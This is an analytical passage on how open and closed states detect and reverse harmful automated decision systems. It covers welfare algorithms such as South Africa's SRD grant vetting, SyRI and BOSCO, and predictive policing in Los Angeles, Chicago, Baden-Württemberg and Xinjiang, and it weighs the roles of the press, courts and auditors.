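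South Africa launched the Social Relief of Distress grant in 2020 and used an automated system to decide who qualified. By October 2024, more than 17 million people had applied and 8.5 million were receiving it, according to Daily Maverick's *High court declares SRD grant regulations unconstitutional, demands urgent reforms for millions* (2025). Some applicants weren't eligible, so the gap between these figures doesn't show how many people the system wrongly rejected.

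Wrongful refusals are harder to count than false debts. Australia could search its accounts for every debt calculated by averaging income and see how much each person had paid. But the record of a refusal doesn't show whether the applicant was poor enough to qualify. Somebody has to investigate her circumstances again, often long after they have changed.

The think tank Institute for Economic Justice and the campaign group #PayTheGrants took the government to court in 2023. Their evidence included sworn statements from 79 applicants. On 23 January 2025, the High Court in Pretoria ruled that the grant's regulations put up barriers that excluded eligible people, and that it was unlawful not to pay applicants the government had already approved (High Court of South Africa's *Institute for Economic Justice v Minister of Social Development* (2025)). According to The Conversation's *Governments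 shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), the court also found the automated vetting itself unconstitutional.

The government sought leave to appeal, and the case was still under appeal in 2026. According to Moonstone's *Court ruling on SRD grant could deepen the government's fiscal crisis*, the ruling would increase both the size of the grant, then R370 a month, and the number of people who get it, so the government might have found it easier to concede a narrower case about the vetting alone. But the regulations specified whom the software had to exclude, so better software under the same rules would still have turned eligible people away.

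### The intervals compared

The dates below are the earliest well-documented ones, but some warnings and press reports in Michigan and South Africa probably came earlier. Robodebt counts as reversed when the government stopped relying on income averaging alone, and MiDAS when its automated fraud decisions ended.

| | Robodebt | MiDAS | South African grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| First harm | July 2015 | October 2013 | 2020 |
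| First warning | 2014, legal advice | By 2015, lawsuit | By 2023, lawsuit |
| First press reports | By December 2016 | No firm date | No firm date |
| First ruling against it | 2016 on single debts, March 2017 on the method | By February 2016 on single appeals, July 2022 on damages | January 2025 |
| Reversal | November 2019 | August 2015 | Not final |
| Refunds promised | May 2020 | Early 2017 | None yet |
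| Main compensation | Due by July 2028 | Approved January 2024 | None yet |
| **First harm to reversal** | 52 months | 22 months | About six years so far |
| **Public challenge to reversal** | 35 months | Both in 2015 | About three years so far |
| **Reversal to main compensation** | Up to 104 months | 101 months | Not started |

Robodebt best fits the view that open states detect failures well but are slow to reverse them. Officials had legal and statistical warnings before the scheme began, and the public knew about its faults within 17 months. Two-thirds of the scheme's 52 months came after that, so better detection after 2016 would have made little difference. South Africa looks similar so far, though much of the delay there came before the lawsuit, and the earlier events are too poorly dated to show how soon officials knew.

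Michigan is an exception. It reversed its system in under two years, but then took more than eight years to compensate people. Australia's delay after reversal will be about as long if the last payments arrive in mid-2028. Both governments promised refunds much sooner, within six months in Australia and about a year and a half in Michigan. Unlike a refund, which requires a record of who paid what, compensation requires agreement on how much to pay for the loss of a home, a year's sleep or a good credit record.

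The three cases show that competitive elections, a free press and independent courts don't guarantee a quick reversal, even when the fault is simple and well known. But three chosen cases can't establish how long failed systems run on average in open states, especially as all three were serious enough to end up in court.

In each case, the error was also expected to save the government money. Averaging produced debts to collect, MiDAS produced fines, and a strict grant test reduced the number of people to pay. The finance ministry would probably object much sooner to a system that paid people too much, so these cases may be better evidence of how open states handle software that wrongs the poor and appears to save money than of how they handle bad software in general.

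## What made governments stop: the press, courts and auditors

Robodebt continued through nearly three years of bad press and ended because of a court case that the government expected to lose. In a wider set of cases, the press played a larger role in stopping bad systems than it did with Robodebt, partly because regulators sometimes start investigating because of something a reporter found.

### Counting the causes

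Redden and colleagues looked for common causes in their list of 61 paused or cancelled systems, which they compiled in 2020 from experts' tips and keyword searches. For each system, they recorded every factor that seemed to have influenced the decision. The counts total 147, or about 2.4 factors per system.

| Factor | Systems | Share of the 61 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubts in government about effectiveness | 31 | 51% |
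| Criticism or protest from civil society | 26 | 43% |
| Critical media investigation | 24 | 39% |
| Legal action | 19 | 31% |
| Concern in government about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 | 21% |
| Critical government review | 12 | 20% |
| Political intervention | 8 | 13% |
| Procurement or ownership problems | 6 | 10% |
| Other | 5 | 8% |
| A company withdrew the system | 3 | 5% |

Doubts about effectiveness top the list of reasons, so agencies may correct themselves more often than the famous scandals suggest. But an agency that drops a system after weeks of bad headlines would probably rather say the system didn't work than admit it was responding to the coverage. The researchers relied largely on published material, so for most systems they could record only the reasons made public.

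The figure for legal action exaggerates the role of the courts, because nine of the 19 cases were city council bans on facial recognition or predictive policing. The other ten were legal challenges. Eight succeeded, one was still pending, and in the last the agency gave up before a judge could review the system. This success rate is inflated because the list excludes systems that were still running, and a failed lawsuit usually leaves a system running.

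Of the 31 systems that agencies stopped after putting them into use, 17 had attracted critical media coverage and 18 ended after a government review or a legal challenge, so at least four had both. Redden and colleagues also report that nearly every critical government review was accompanied by critical coverage. The counts don't show whether the coverage or the review came first, and reporters may have been writing about the review.

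The list includes no closed states, so it can't show whether they stop bad systems by other means. A more basic problem is that it leaves out systems that should have been stopped but weren't. Critical media investigations preceded 39 per cent of the 61 decisions, but nobody knows how often reporters investigated bad systems that kept running. If they investigated 39 per cent of those too, there would be no sign that their work made any difference.

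### From discovery to shutdown

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024), a later study, includes some of the missing cases. It examines 40 systems that critics had tried to stop, of which 24 had ended and the rest were still in use. The cases include commercial products such as chatbots, and 16 of the campaigns took place outside the United States. The researchers chose well-documented cases from several fields, so 24 out of 40 doesn't show how often such campaigns succeed. But they could compare systems that ended within days with others that lasted for years.

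Researchers divide a campaign against a system into six phases: discovery, diagnosis, dissemination, dialogue, decision and death. People first discover that the system exists or that it is doing harm. Critics then diagnose the problem by testing the system or obtaining documents about it, and spread what they learn. The agency answers them, or refuses to, and decides whether to repair, keep or abandon the system. "Death" covers winding the system down, including what happens to people it has already harmed. A campaign can skip phases or return to earlier ones.

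Arkansas adopted an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people would get through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. It cut many people's hours severely. One woman wrote to ask the state to turn it off and go back to assessment by a person, and nobody in the state could explain why her hours had fallen. Officials resisted for three years, until a state court invalidated the system. The state then had to pay $460,000 to three plaintiffs, but hundreds of others with similar cuts got nothing.

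Most of the 24 systems ended because the organisation running them chose to stop. Systems that a court or regulator had to end lasted significantly longer, often by years. This doesn't prove that suing is a slow way to stop a system. An agency that is willing to stop will usually do so before a judge rules, so the cases that reach a ruling mostly involve agencies that have refused.

Johnson and colleagues also found that consumer products ended sooner than systems that governments used to make decisions about people. People know when they are using a chatbot and can stop, but they may never learn that an agency has scored them. Systems were also harder to stop when other procedures depended on them. When courts struck down software for allocating care, officials had to train human assessors quickly. A government that converts half its operations to AI agents within two years could face a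 much larger version of this problem, especially if it has moved the old staff to other work.

When organisations stopped using a system, most didn't reconsider the decisions it had already made, so they seldom repaired past harm. Oregon, for example, didn't reopen child welfare investigations that it had closed while using a screening tool. Idaho was an exception, because a legal settlement guaranteed that people whose home-care budgets an algorithm had cut would keep their original budgets.

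### Sudden disasters and slow ones

The best-known argument for the press as a safeguard is the economist Amartya Sen's claim, in *Development as Freedom* (1999), that no major famine had ever occurred in a functioning democracy with a free press. Famines usually threaten a small share of the population, so a government can prevent most of them by replacing lost incomes, and elections and newspapers give it a strong reason to do so. Newspapers also alert the central government to problems that local officials would rather hide. During China's famine of 1958–61, which killed as many as 30 million people, officials inflated their harvest reports so much that the authorities thought they had 100 million tonnes more grain than they did.

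Sen didn't think a free press prevents every kind of hunger. Mild, constant hunger isn't news in the way a famine is, even when it affects millions of people. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), he and Jean Drèze pointed out that India had avoided famine since independence but had done much less about everyday undernourishment. They estimated that, because India's ordinary death rate was so much higher than China's, India had more extra deaths every eight years or so than China's famine had caused in total.

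Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess tested part of Sen's argument in *The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness* (2002), using data on 16 Indian states from 1958 to 1992. They asked whether state governments distributed more food after a bad harvest, and whether they responded more strongly where more people read newspapers. When food production fell by 10 per cent, a state with median newspaper circulation increased public food distribution by about 1 per cent, and a state at the 75th percentile by about 2.3 per cent. Overall, 1 per cent higher circulation was associated with 2.4 per cent more food distribution and 5.5 per cent more spending on disaster relief. Newspapers in regional languages accounted for the effect, perhaps because they covered local suffering that the English and Hindi papers missed.

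These estimates are good evidence that newspapers make governments respond faster, though people who read newspapers may also be better at demanding help in other ways. They are weaker evidence about censorship, because India's press was free for nearly the whole period and the study compares states with more and fewer readers. It's also easier for politicians to send food after a flood than to withdraw a system they launched themselves.

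Software failures fit Sen's distinction between sudden and slow harm fairly well. In 2020, British exam boards used an algorithm to standardise the grades of students who couldn't sit their A-levels, the school-leaving exams that decide university places. Students all got their grades on the same morning, knew that an algorithm had lowered many of the grades, and protested in the streets. The government gave way four days later, and according to Johnson and colleagues the boards replaced every algorithmic grade with one based on teachers' assessments. Robodebt's victims, by contrast, got letters about separate debts over several years.

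Press coverage can make a government stop quickly even without public protest. Oregon had been piloting a tool to predict child maltreatment for four years when the Associated Press published a story about it. Ron Wyden, a US senator from the state, immediately questioned the department about racial bias, and two weeks after the story the department decided to stop using the tool. The story probably had much of its effect through Wyden, who could embarrass the agency. This pressure came only after four years of piloting, so the two weeks were only the last part of the correction lag.

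Oregon and Australia may have reacted so differently because Australia's government was counting on the savings from Robodebt. Johnson and colleagues likewise find that an organisation's reasons for adopting a system affect whether it gives the system up. The press can also push governments towards systems like Robodebt, as Dutch reports of benefit fraud did in 2013.

### SyRI: a system the state wouldn't explain

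A court can act without public protest or a victim who attracts sympathy, as long as someone brings a case. In 2020, Dutch judges struck down the law behind SyRI (System Risk Indication), a government tool for finding benefit, tax and labour-law fraud. SyRI was separate from the tax office's childcare benefit model. A group of public bodies, such as a city council and the tax office, would ask the social affairs minister to run it. The minister's staff combined those bodies' files on people's work, taxes, housing, property and fines, and the software produced a "risk report" on anyone who seemed worth investigating.

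The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) describes how SyRI developed from earlier neighbourhood investigations. Between 2008 and 2014, officials used SyRI or its precursors in 22 projects, and 19 of the 21 completed projects targeted particular neighbourhoods. Officials didn't separately notify people who were the subject of a risk report. People could find out by asking, but few would think to ask if they had never heard of the system.

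That made it hard for anyone with a personal grievance to sue. The case, filed in March 2018, came instead from a Dutch lawyers' committee for human rights, two civil liberties groups, an association for psychotherapists' practices, a council representing benefit claimants, and two writers. A trade union federation joined them, and they won on 5 February 2020.

The ruling rests on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. A state may interfere with private life for purposes such as economic welfare, but it must strike a fair balance between the benefit to society and the intrusion. The judges accepted that detecting fraud was a "pressing social need", according to OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states*. They also held that a state has a special responsibility to get the balance right when it applies new technology.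 They found the use of SyRI "insufficiently transparent and verifiable", so the legislation had no binding effect.

The government's secrecy about SyRI counted against it in court. Leiden University's *Risk profiling act SyRI off the table* (2020) reports that the judges, lacking more information, thought SyRI might discriminate against people in poor neighbourhoods because of their income or migrant background. The claimants didn't have to prove that it did. Johnson and colleagues write that SyRI falsely predicted that thousands of people had committed fraud, but the judgment didn't depend on the number of false predictions. The state lost because outsiders couldn't check the system, which sets a strong precedent for people who suspect a fault but can't get the evidence.

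The ruling was also limited. It didn't ban the government from linking files or order it to publish its risk model, and it covered only the law "in its current form", so parliament could still write a better one. The government chose not to appeal.

SyRI's legal basis took effect in January 2014, so the law stood for just over six years. The lawsuit took less than two of them. Before that, the courts couldn't act because nobody had sued, and lawsuits like this are expensive. In Idaho, the lawyers who challenged the cuts to home-care budgets spent more than $40,000 on experts and 2,000 hours of their own time, about a year's work for one person.

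Other courts have stopped systems without measuring how often the systems were wrong. Redden and colleagues give the legal grounds for six successful challenges, and only the one in Indiana was about automation that had performed badly. In Houston, a system for assessing education had denied people due process. In Poland, software that scored unemployed people violated a constitutional right to privacy. Arguments like these are useful to people who can't see a system's data, but they can miss wrong decisions, because an agency can follow a fair procedure, publish its rules, respect privacy and still get a fifth of its decisions wrong.

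### Seven years for BOSCO's source code

In September 2025, Spain's Supreme Court ruled on whether people may read the code of a program that makes decisions about them. The program, BOSCO, is government software that checks whether a household qualifies for a discount on its electricity bill. Civio, a group that campaigns for open government, built a website to help people apply and came to believe that BOSCO was rejecting some who qualified, including some widowed pensioners. Civio asked for the source code in 2018.

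The Spanish government refused to give Civio the code of an automated system that decides about social benefits. Spain's transparency council gave Civio a right to the technical specification and test results but not the code, and two lower courts agreed. The state argued that disclosure would violate its intellectual property and make the software easier to attack. The Supreme Court accepted that both interests were real but ordered the government to hand over the code, because neither outweighed the public's right to know how such a system makes decisions. The judges also thought that outside scrutiny could make the code more secure.

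The Dutch court stopped a system without finding an error in it, while the Spanish court left its system running but gave critics a way to look for errors. Civio's approach works better for simple software. BOSCO applies fixed rules, so a programmer can compare the code with the regulations and find the line that excludes a widow. A machine-learning model's code reveals very little without the trained model and some data to test it on. Even for BOSCO, the ruling took seven years. Meanwhile, anyone the software wrongly rejected had to spot the mistake and challenge the decision alone.

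### What auditors can inspect

An auditor can investigate before a victim comes forward or anyone sues. A state auditor can usually demand an agency's files, contracts and test results, question its staff, and redo a random sample of its decisions by hand. Redoing the sample produces an error rate, which reporters and judges rarely have.

Twelve of the 61 systems had a critical review by an official body. Eight of the twelve were in policing and law, and five were in Canada. The reviewers included inspectors general, privacy commissioners, parliamentary committees and Poland's audit office. Most such bodies can only recommend changes. Their reviews can also go badly wrong if the agency misleads them, as happened when the Australian ombudsman cleared Robodebt.

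Sometimes an agency can't show an auditor how its software works because it doesn't know. Redden and colleagues describe a child welfare pilot in Los Angeles County, where officials couldn't see how different variables affected a family's risk score. The county decided not to proceed. In Massachusetts, a commission on bail reform worried that defendants would struggle to challenge a supplier's secret model, and the state senate declined to introduce one. These officials sensibly stopped early, but an agency with a deadline might buy the product anyway.

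People outside government have audited systems they have no access to. In Missouri, legal aid groups and researchers worked with home-care nurses to fill out assessments for 1,200 patients and estimate how a proposed algorithm would affect them. The state had published its plan in advance, and Johnson and colleagues mention the case when they argue that early notice can lead an agency to abandon a system before it harms anyone. In Spain, a nonprofit telephoned women whom a police tool had assessed for their risk of further violence. Such audits can be persuasive, but they depend on volunteers, who may not be typical. Auditors also need some idea of what the software measures. Jordan's government refuses to release the indicators of poverty that its algorithm uses to allocate cash aid, and the system was still running when Johnson and colleagues wrote about it.

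### Britain's register

No one can audit a system without knowing it exists. Redden and colleagues therefore recommended that every level of government keep up-to-date public registers, and Britain has one of the more ambitious. Under its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, departments publish a record of each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions or deals directly with the public. Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025) reproduces a minister's statement that departments and arm's-length bodies, which are government bodies that operate with some independence from ministers, have had to comply since February 2024.

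The duty to publish a record is government policy with no law behind it. In an answer in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026), the technology minister Ian Murray said that the government enforces it mainly through its controls on digital spending. Before a team gets money for a tool, it must commit to publishing a record. The check is well placed, since few teams can ignore the people who approve their budgets. But a tool that needs no new money might escape it, such as when a supplier adds an AI feature to software that a department already owns. A team can also promise a record and publish it late.

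An MP asked Murray how many AI tools central government was using. He didn't give a number, and said no mandated mechanism "centrally tallies every operational tool". When asked separately whether the government kept a register of AI systems, he pointed to the transparency standard and said departments were adding records regularly, as Parallel Parliament also shows. He gave both answers in February 2026, two years after the standard became compulsory.

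The National Audit Office had already met this problem when it reviewed the government's use of AI in 2024. It had to survey public bodies, and 37 per cent of the 87 that replied said they had deployed some AI. The Public Accounts Committee (2025), a group of MPs that examines government spending, questioned senior officials about the review in January 2025. A survey helps, but it depends on each body knowing what its own staff use and being willing to report it. An auditor needs a complete list to pick systems at random, including those that nobody has complained about.

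In November 2026, Ben Spencer, a Conservative MP, asked departments one at a time whether they used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, from developers in China. The Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, replied that it didn't, according to UK Parliament's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2026). The Foreign Office gave a narrower reply in UK Parliament's *China* (2026), saying that it doesn't make such generative models available to staff on its cloud platforms. That doesn't rule out a model running elsewhere or inside a supplier's product. The government lacked a good central inventory of its AI, which would have let a minister answer for every department at once, using the same definition.

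### Reporters need records, and courts need claimants

Missing records hinder reporters as well as auditors. Thomas (2026), in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, reports the result of a freedom of information request to the defence ministry. The ministry had no central record of when staff used AI to write policy, and left individuals to check the output. Freedom of information laws generally require a ministry to release only the records it already holds, so if a chatbot's false claim ended up in a defence policy, a reporter would have no central record of the AI use to request.

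Canada's response to Clearview AI shows how the press and regulators can work together. Clearview, an American company, collected people's photographs and sold facial recognition to police forces. Journalists' reports about this led Canada's privacy commissioners to open a joint investigation. In 2020, the company told the commissioners that it would stop offering the service in Canada. The reporters had no power to inspect the company, and the commissioners had apparently not been looking for it. Without both the reports and the investigation, Clearview might have stayed in Canada much longer.

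Courts depend on others in the same way, because people can't sue over a system they have never heard of. Redden and colleagues found that the press often revealed systems that few people had known about. Court cases also help reporters by forcing governments to explain themselves in public. Private hearings, like those on individual Robodebt debts, lose much of this benefit.

So the press, courts and auditors depend on one another, and one can't be counted on to make up for the loss of another. If a government jailed its journalists but left its courts and auditors alone, many of the cases that begin with a news story would still never start. An open government can do similar damage by adopting software so quickly that nobody records what was bought, where it runs or whom it affects.

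Central control could help with this last problem. A government that ran all its agents on one shared platform, as the Emirates could with FedAI, would have the complete list that British ministers lack. Its auditors could start sampling right away, but reporters and claimants could use the list only if the government published it.

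## Predictive policing in open and closed states

People who get a false debt notice know it's false. A man whom police software wrongly marks as dangerous usually doesn't know the software exists, and nobody can prove what he would have done if the police had left him alone. The police also learn little from a bad forecast. If they find crime where the software sent them, the forecast seems right, and if they find none, they can say their presence deterred it. Reporters, judges and auditors therefore have less evidence than they did with Robodebt, even in an open state.

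### Predicting places and predicting people

Predictive policing software forecasts either where crime will happen or who will be involved in it. The Los Angeles police used PredPol, which forecast where crimes would happen. According to the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019), PredPol analysed ten years of records on the type, place and time of crimes, then marked small boxes on a map where it predicted thefts of cars, or from cars, in the next 12 hours. Officers drove to the boxes when they weren't answering calls.

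PRECOBS, used in the German state of Baden-Württemberg, is based on the simpler idea that burglars often strike again near a recent break-in within days. Criminologists call this near-repeat burglary. When a new burglary looked like the start of such a series, the software proposed an alert for the 500 metres around it, usually for seven days, and a police officer decided whether to accept it.

Other software scores people. Operation LASER, also in Los Angeles, combined patrol zones with a points system for "chronic offenders". Under its original rules, a person got five points each for gang membership, being on parole or probation, any arrest with a handgun and any violent crime on their record, and one point for each "quality police contact" in the past two years. Chicago's software estimated a person's risk of shooting someone or being shot in the next 18 months.

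A bad forecast about a place wastes patrol time and exposes anyone there to extra stops, while one about a person can affect how police treat him in repeated encounters.

### How patrols produce the evidence for more patrols

Dividing patrols in proportion to past arrests preserves an old bias, as the earlier example of two districts showed. If the police instead keep moving patrols to the district that looks worst, the bias grows. Suppose again that districts A and B have equal crime, and that each patrol makes one arrest a month in either district. The police start with 55 patrols in A and 45 in B, and each month they move ten patrols to the district with more arrests.

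| Month | Patrols in A | Patrols in B | Arrests in A | Arrests in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 45 | 55 | 45 |
| 2 | 65 | 35 | 65 | 35 |
| 3 | 75 | 25 | 75 | 25 |
| 4 | 85 | 15 | 85 | 15 |
| 5 | 95 | 5 | 95 | 5 |

By the fifth month, A appears to have nineteen times as much crime as B. All 100 people arrested each month may be guilty, in which case their trials wouldn't expose the mistake. Residents of A get far more police attention than residents of B for the same behaviour, and victims in B get very little protection.

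The loop depends on the police finding the crimes themselves. If households in each district report 200 burglaries a month, the counts stay equal wherever the patrols go, and software trained on them would split the patrols evenly. (Reports have their own bias, since people who distrust the police report less.) PredPol and PRECOBS forecast car crime and burglary, which the police mostly hear about from victims, so the loop should be fairly weak for those crimes. It should be much stronger for drug offences, which officers find by looking for them.

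A points system can create the same loop for one person. Two men on probation, each with one handgun arrest, would both start with ten points. If the first lives in a heavily patrolled area and has six recorded police contacts, he has 16 points, while the second, with one contact, has 11. The first man is more likely to be put on the list of people for officers to seek out, and each new contact can then raise his score. Los Angeles police staff told the inspector general that only contacts involving a gun counted, which would weaken the loop, but their written instructions didn't define a contact.

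### Los Angeles: seven years without a clear result

LASER began in September 2011 in Newton, one of the city's 21 police areas. Homicides there fell from 36 in 2011 to 16 in 2012, and the department's research partner credited the programme. By 2018, the department had extended it to 16 areas. The inspector general knew of no later study, and one year of good results in one area is weak evidence for a citywide programme.

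The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a local campaign group, published a critical report in May 2018 and asked for an official review, according to MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can’t measure PredPol’s effect on crime*. The group argued that the tools relied on data collected through racial profiling, Courthouse News reported. That August, the city's police commission ordered the review and the department suspended its list of chronic offenders, seven months before the inspector general published anything.

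The list was supposed to consist of the 12 highest scorers in each area. But of the eight areas the inspector general visited, two didn't use the points at all and five chose people based on informal referrals from officers. The database listed 637 people, 112 of whom had no points. Of the 255 people with a detailed score, 44 per cent had at most one arrest for violent crime.

The programme also seems to have affected most of these people less than one might expect. Almost 30 per cent had no recorded follow-up, and when officers went looking for someone on the list, they failed to find them about 70 per cent of the time. Only one misconduct complaint appeared to arise from a person's place on the list, but this is weak reassurance because only four of the eight areas sent people letters telling them they were on it. It was also unclear from the records whether many of the stops and arrests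 were related to LASER.

The racial make-up of the list roughly matched that of people arrested for serious violent crimes. This doesn't fully answer the Coalition's complaint about how the police gather their data. But serious violence usually has a victim who reports it, so these arrests should depend less on patrols than drug arrests do.

The inspector general couldn't establish whether the patrols reduced crime. Just over half of the police hours recorded in LASER zones came from parked, empty cars, partly because three zones contained police buildings. Violent crime fell by 5 per cent inside the zones and 4 per cent outside them. For PredPol, one tracking system recorded 3,877 hours of patrols in the Devonshire area in a year and another recorded 901. About three-quarters of the visits to PredPol's boxes in January 2019 lasted less than a minute.

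An earlier field experiment produced better evidence for PredPol. Patrols that followed its forecasts reduced expected crime by 7.4 per cent, about twice the reduction from analysts' forecasts. A second study found no significant change in the share of arrests that involved minorities. However, PredPol's founders were among the researchers, and the department never kept good enough records to show whether the benefit lasted in ordinary use.

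According to Redden and colleagues, LASER ended in 2018 and PredPol in 2020. The police chief, Michel Moore, said PredPol ended because of budget pressure during the pandemic. The department had already told the inspector general that it planned to move to "precision policing", which combines crime analysis with neighbourhood engagement. It was also working on a narrower list of offenders, with a right to appeal. So public criticism stopped the list in its original form, but the department still intended to single out likely offenders.

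### Chicago: nearly 400,000 scores

In 2013, Chicago police piloted a software-generated list of 426 people predicted to be most at risk of gun violence. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, found that people on the list were no less likely to be shot than a comparison group, but more likely to be arrested for a shooting. Officers may have treated a list meant for prevention as a list of suspects.

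The Chicago Police Department said it was already using the fifth version of its predictive risk model by the time researchers published their evaluation of the first. According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department’s Predictive Risk Models* (2020), nobody evaluated versions two to five. An agency that keeps replacing its software can dismiss bad results as out of date without showing that the new version is better.

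The list had also grown to 399,412 people by July 2018, because the software scored everyone arrested in the four years before the calculation. Someone arrested for speeding could get a score, while a gunshot victim with no arrests couldn't, even though predicting who would be shot was half the software's purpose. The software also counted arrests that never led to a conviction.

The police didn't update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019. Each score was an 18-month forecast, so every score in use had expired by the last 11 months of that period. Officers also misunderstood what the scores meant. One district commander estimated that about 95 per cent of the people with a score were gang members or associates, but 16 per cent were confirmed members according to the department's own data. Scores appeared in arrest reports, and prosecutors sometimes received them.

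The *Chicago Sun-Times* obtained a version of the list after a long legal battle. In 2017, it reported that the list included people never charged with a violent crime or illegal gun possession, according to KSL's *Chicago police end effort to predict gun offenders, victims*. The scoring continued for about two more years, until the police shut it down on 1 November 2019, a month after their federal grant ended. They had made no plan to pay for it themselves and didn't have a copy of the model, which a university team had built and run.

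The programme therefore seems to have ended, after more than seven years, mainly for lack of money. The Chicago Office of Inspector General published its findings in January 2020, too late to have caused the shutdown, though its questions may have made the police less keen to find new funding. Police continued to visit people considered at risk, using referrals from other sources, and the department said it might build another predictive programme.

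### Baden-Württemberg tests its software properly

The police began a six-month trial of the PRECOBS software in Stuttgart and Karlsruhe in October 2015 and hired researchers from a Max Planck Institute to evaluate it. The results were inconclusive, which was partly why the police stopped using the software when its licence ran out in December 2016. They began a second trial in August 2017. Two months later, Baden-Württemberg's data protection commissioner (LfDI) drew public attention to the first evaluation with *Big Data bei der Polizei* (2017), which says that the software had hardly any positive effects.

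The second trial showed what happens when the police don't act on a forecast, which neither American city could show. *Predictive Policing als Instrument zur Prävention von Wohnungseinbruchdiebstahl* (Gerstner and Dohse, 2023) describes how the software's operators entered each accepted alert into a web page that decided at random whether to send it to the local police. The local police never heard about the other alerts and handled those burglaries as usual. The researchers argued that withholding alerts was ethically acceptable because nobody had shown that they prevented burglaries, and acting on them tied up officers who might have been more useful elsewhere.

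Each alert that the police acted on prevented about 0.3 further burglaries on average, compared with roughly 0.4 follow-up burglaries per alert in the control group. The evidence for this large proportional effect is shaky. The simple comparisons between the two groups weren't statistically significant and pointed in opposite directions for different kinds of alert. The effect became significant only after the researchers adjusted for other factors, including the density of police patrols. The alerts themselves increased patrol density, so the adjusted figure is hard to interpret.

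Even if the effect was real, it took a lot of police time. Stuttgart's police spent about 79 hours on each alert, or roughly 260 hours per burglary prevented, at 0.3 burglaries per alert. The researchers also couldn't rule out that burglars had moved to a neighbouring town. Recorded burglaries across Germany had fallen by about 30 per cent between 2015 and 2017, and without a control group, the police could easily have credited the software with much of that decline.

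Baden-Württemberg dropped PRECOBS in 2019, according to Redden and colleagues, about four years after it started. No scandal forced the decision, and the police already had evidence that the benefit was modest at best. This looks like a good example of an agency correcting itself, helped by having started with a pilot and invited outsiders to measure the results. It informed the public less well, since the results of the experiment came out only in 2023.

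The state is now preparing to use Gotham, a platform from the American company Palantir. Gotham mainly searches and connects police data, so it doesn't directly replace the burglary alerts, but it could affect many more people than they did. In July 2026, questions in the state parliament about its cost and timetable went unanswered, and an opposition motion to abandon it failed, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Polizei-Software Gotham*. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Trotz NRW-Ausstieg* reports that by December the state expected to have Gotham ready within the year and was also examining alternatives.

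### Xinjiang's police platform

Since about 2016, police in Xinjiang, a region in western China, have used the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to decide which residents to investigate. Most of its targets are Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) reports that the platform combines biometric, medical, electricity, location and phone data. Some of the cameras connected to it run software designed to recognise Uyghurs. Its data collection is advanced, but simple rules, rather than machine-learning predictions, determine whom the authorities detain.

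Much of what outsiders know about those rules comes from a phone app that officials used to enter data and receive orders. Human Rights Watch, a campaign group, reverse-engineered the app with a German security firm and published the results in *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). The app listed 36 types of people for officials to watch for. It treated lawful behaviour as suspicious, including using a lot of electricity, avoiding the front door or having certain foreign messaging apps. If a household's electricity use was unusual, an official had to visit, choose an explanation from a list and record whether the police should investigate further. The app also appeared to score officials on how well they did their tasks, which would have given them little reason to skip a visit they thought was pointless.

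According to a leaked police bulletin in the *China Cables*, which the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in November 2019, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious during one week in June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training" camps and placed 706 in criminal detention, together about two-thirds of those flagged. In 2020, Human Rights Watch analysed a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture and concluded that the authorities had detained the vast majority for lawful, non-violent behaviour. One woman was on the list because of calls from her sister's foreign number.

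The Chinese government rejects this account. Its embassy in London called the *China Cables* a fabrication, and said that the camps were vocational training centres and that there had been no terrorist attack in Xinjiang for three years. In December 2019, the region's chairman announced that all the trainees had graduated. Even if there were no attacks, that wouldn't show that the platform picked the right people, because detention on this scale would probably include some of the few who might have planned one.

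People inside Xinjiang leaked documents at great personal risk, but foreign organisations had to publish them. No Chinese newspaper could have fought the police for the list, as the *Sun-Times* did, and no local inspector published a review. The best-documented official reaction to the leaks was greater secrecy. The Associated Press reported in December 2019 that regional officials were deleting data and destroying documents.

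No outside finding is known to have changed the platform's rules or stopped its use. The government could have changed some rules privately, and foreign pressure may have influenced its announcement about the camps. But Sania and colleagues, who gathered most of their sources in mid-2025, list the platform among the systems that were still expanding.

### Six systems in six countries

Sania and colleagues also studied five other systems to find out which features help a government behave in authoritarian ways and whether those features differ by regime. They followed each system through ten stages, from the original idea and purchase to testing, oversight and current use. Their evidence came from official documents, audits, investigative journalism and leaked material.

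| System | Country | Use | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety cameras | United States | Reading number plates | Expanding |
| Facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | Finding suspects in public places | Expanding |
| SlimmeCheck | Netherlands | Detecting welfare fraud in Amsterdam | Dismantled after bias audits |
| Lavender | Israel | Identifying military targets in Gaza | Reportedly no longer in use |
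| Joint operations platform | China | Flagging people in Xinjiang | Expanding |
| Sfera | Russia | Face payment on the Moscow metro | Expanding |

Both democracies and autocracies connected databases that the government or businesses had created for other purposes, and both relied on human checks that didn't work. Police who search Flock's records have to give a reason, for example, but many reasons are so vague that an auditor can't judge them. Israeli analysts reportedly spent 20 seconds on each target that Lavender suggested, just long enough to confirm that the person was male.

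Sania and colleagues expected the features to vary greatly by regime but found no clear pattern. Central control made it easier for rulers to avoid checks on their power, as in Xinjiang and Moscow. But Flock's network, spread across thousands of American cities, police forces, businesses and neighbourhood groups, was hard to regulate because nobody was clearly responsible for it. Bernard (2026), in *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism*, notes one difference that does follow regime type. The Chinese and Russian systems were used to control information and to act against people before they protested, while safeguards that existed mainly on paper were more of a problem in the American and Israeli systems.

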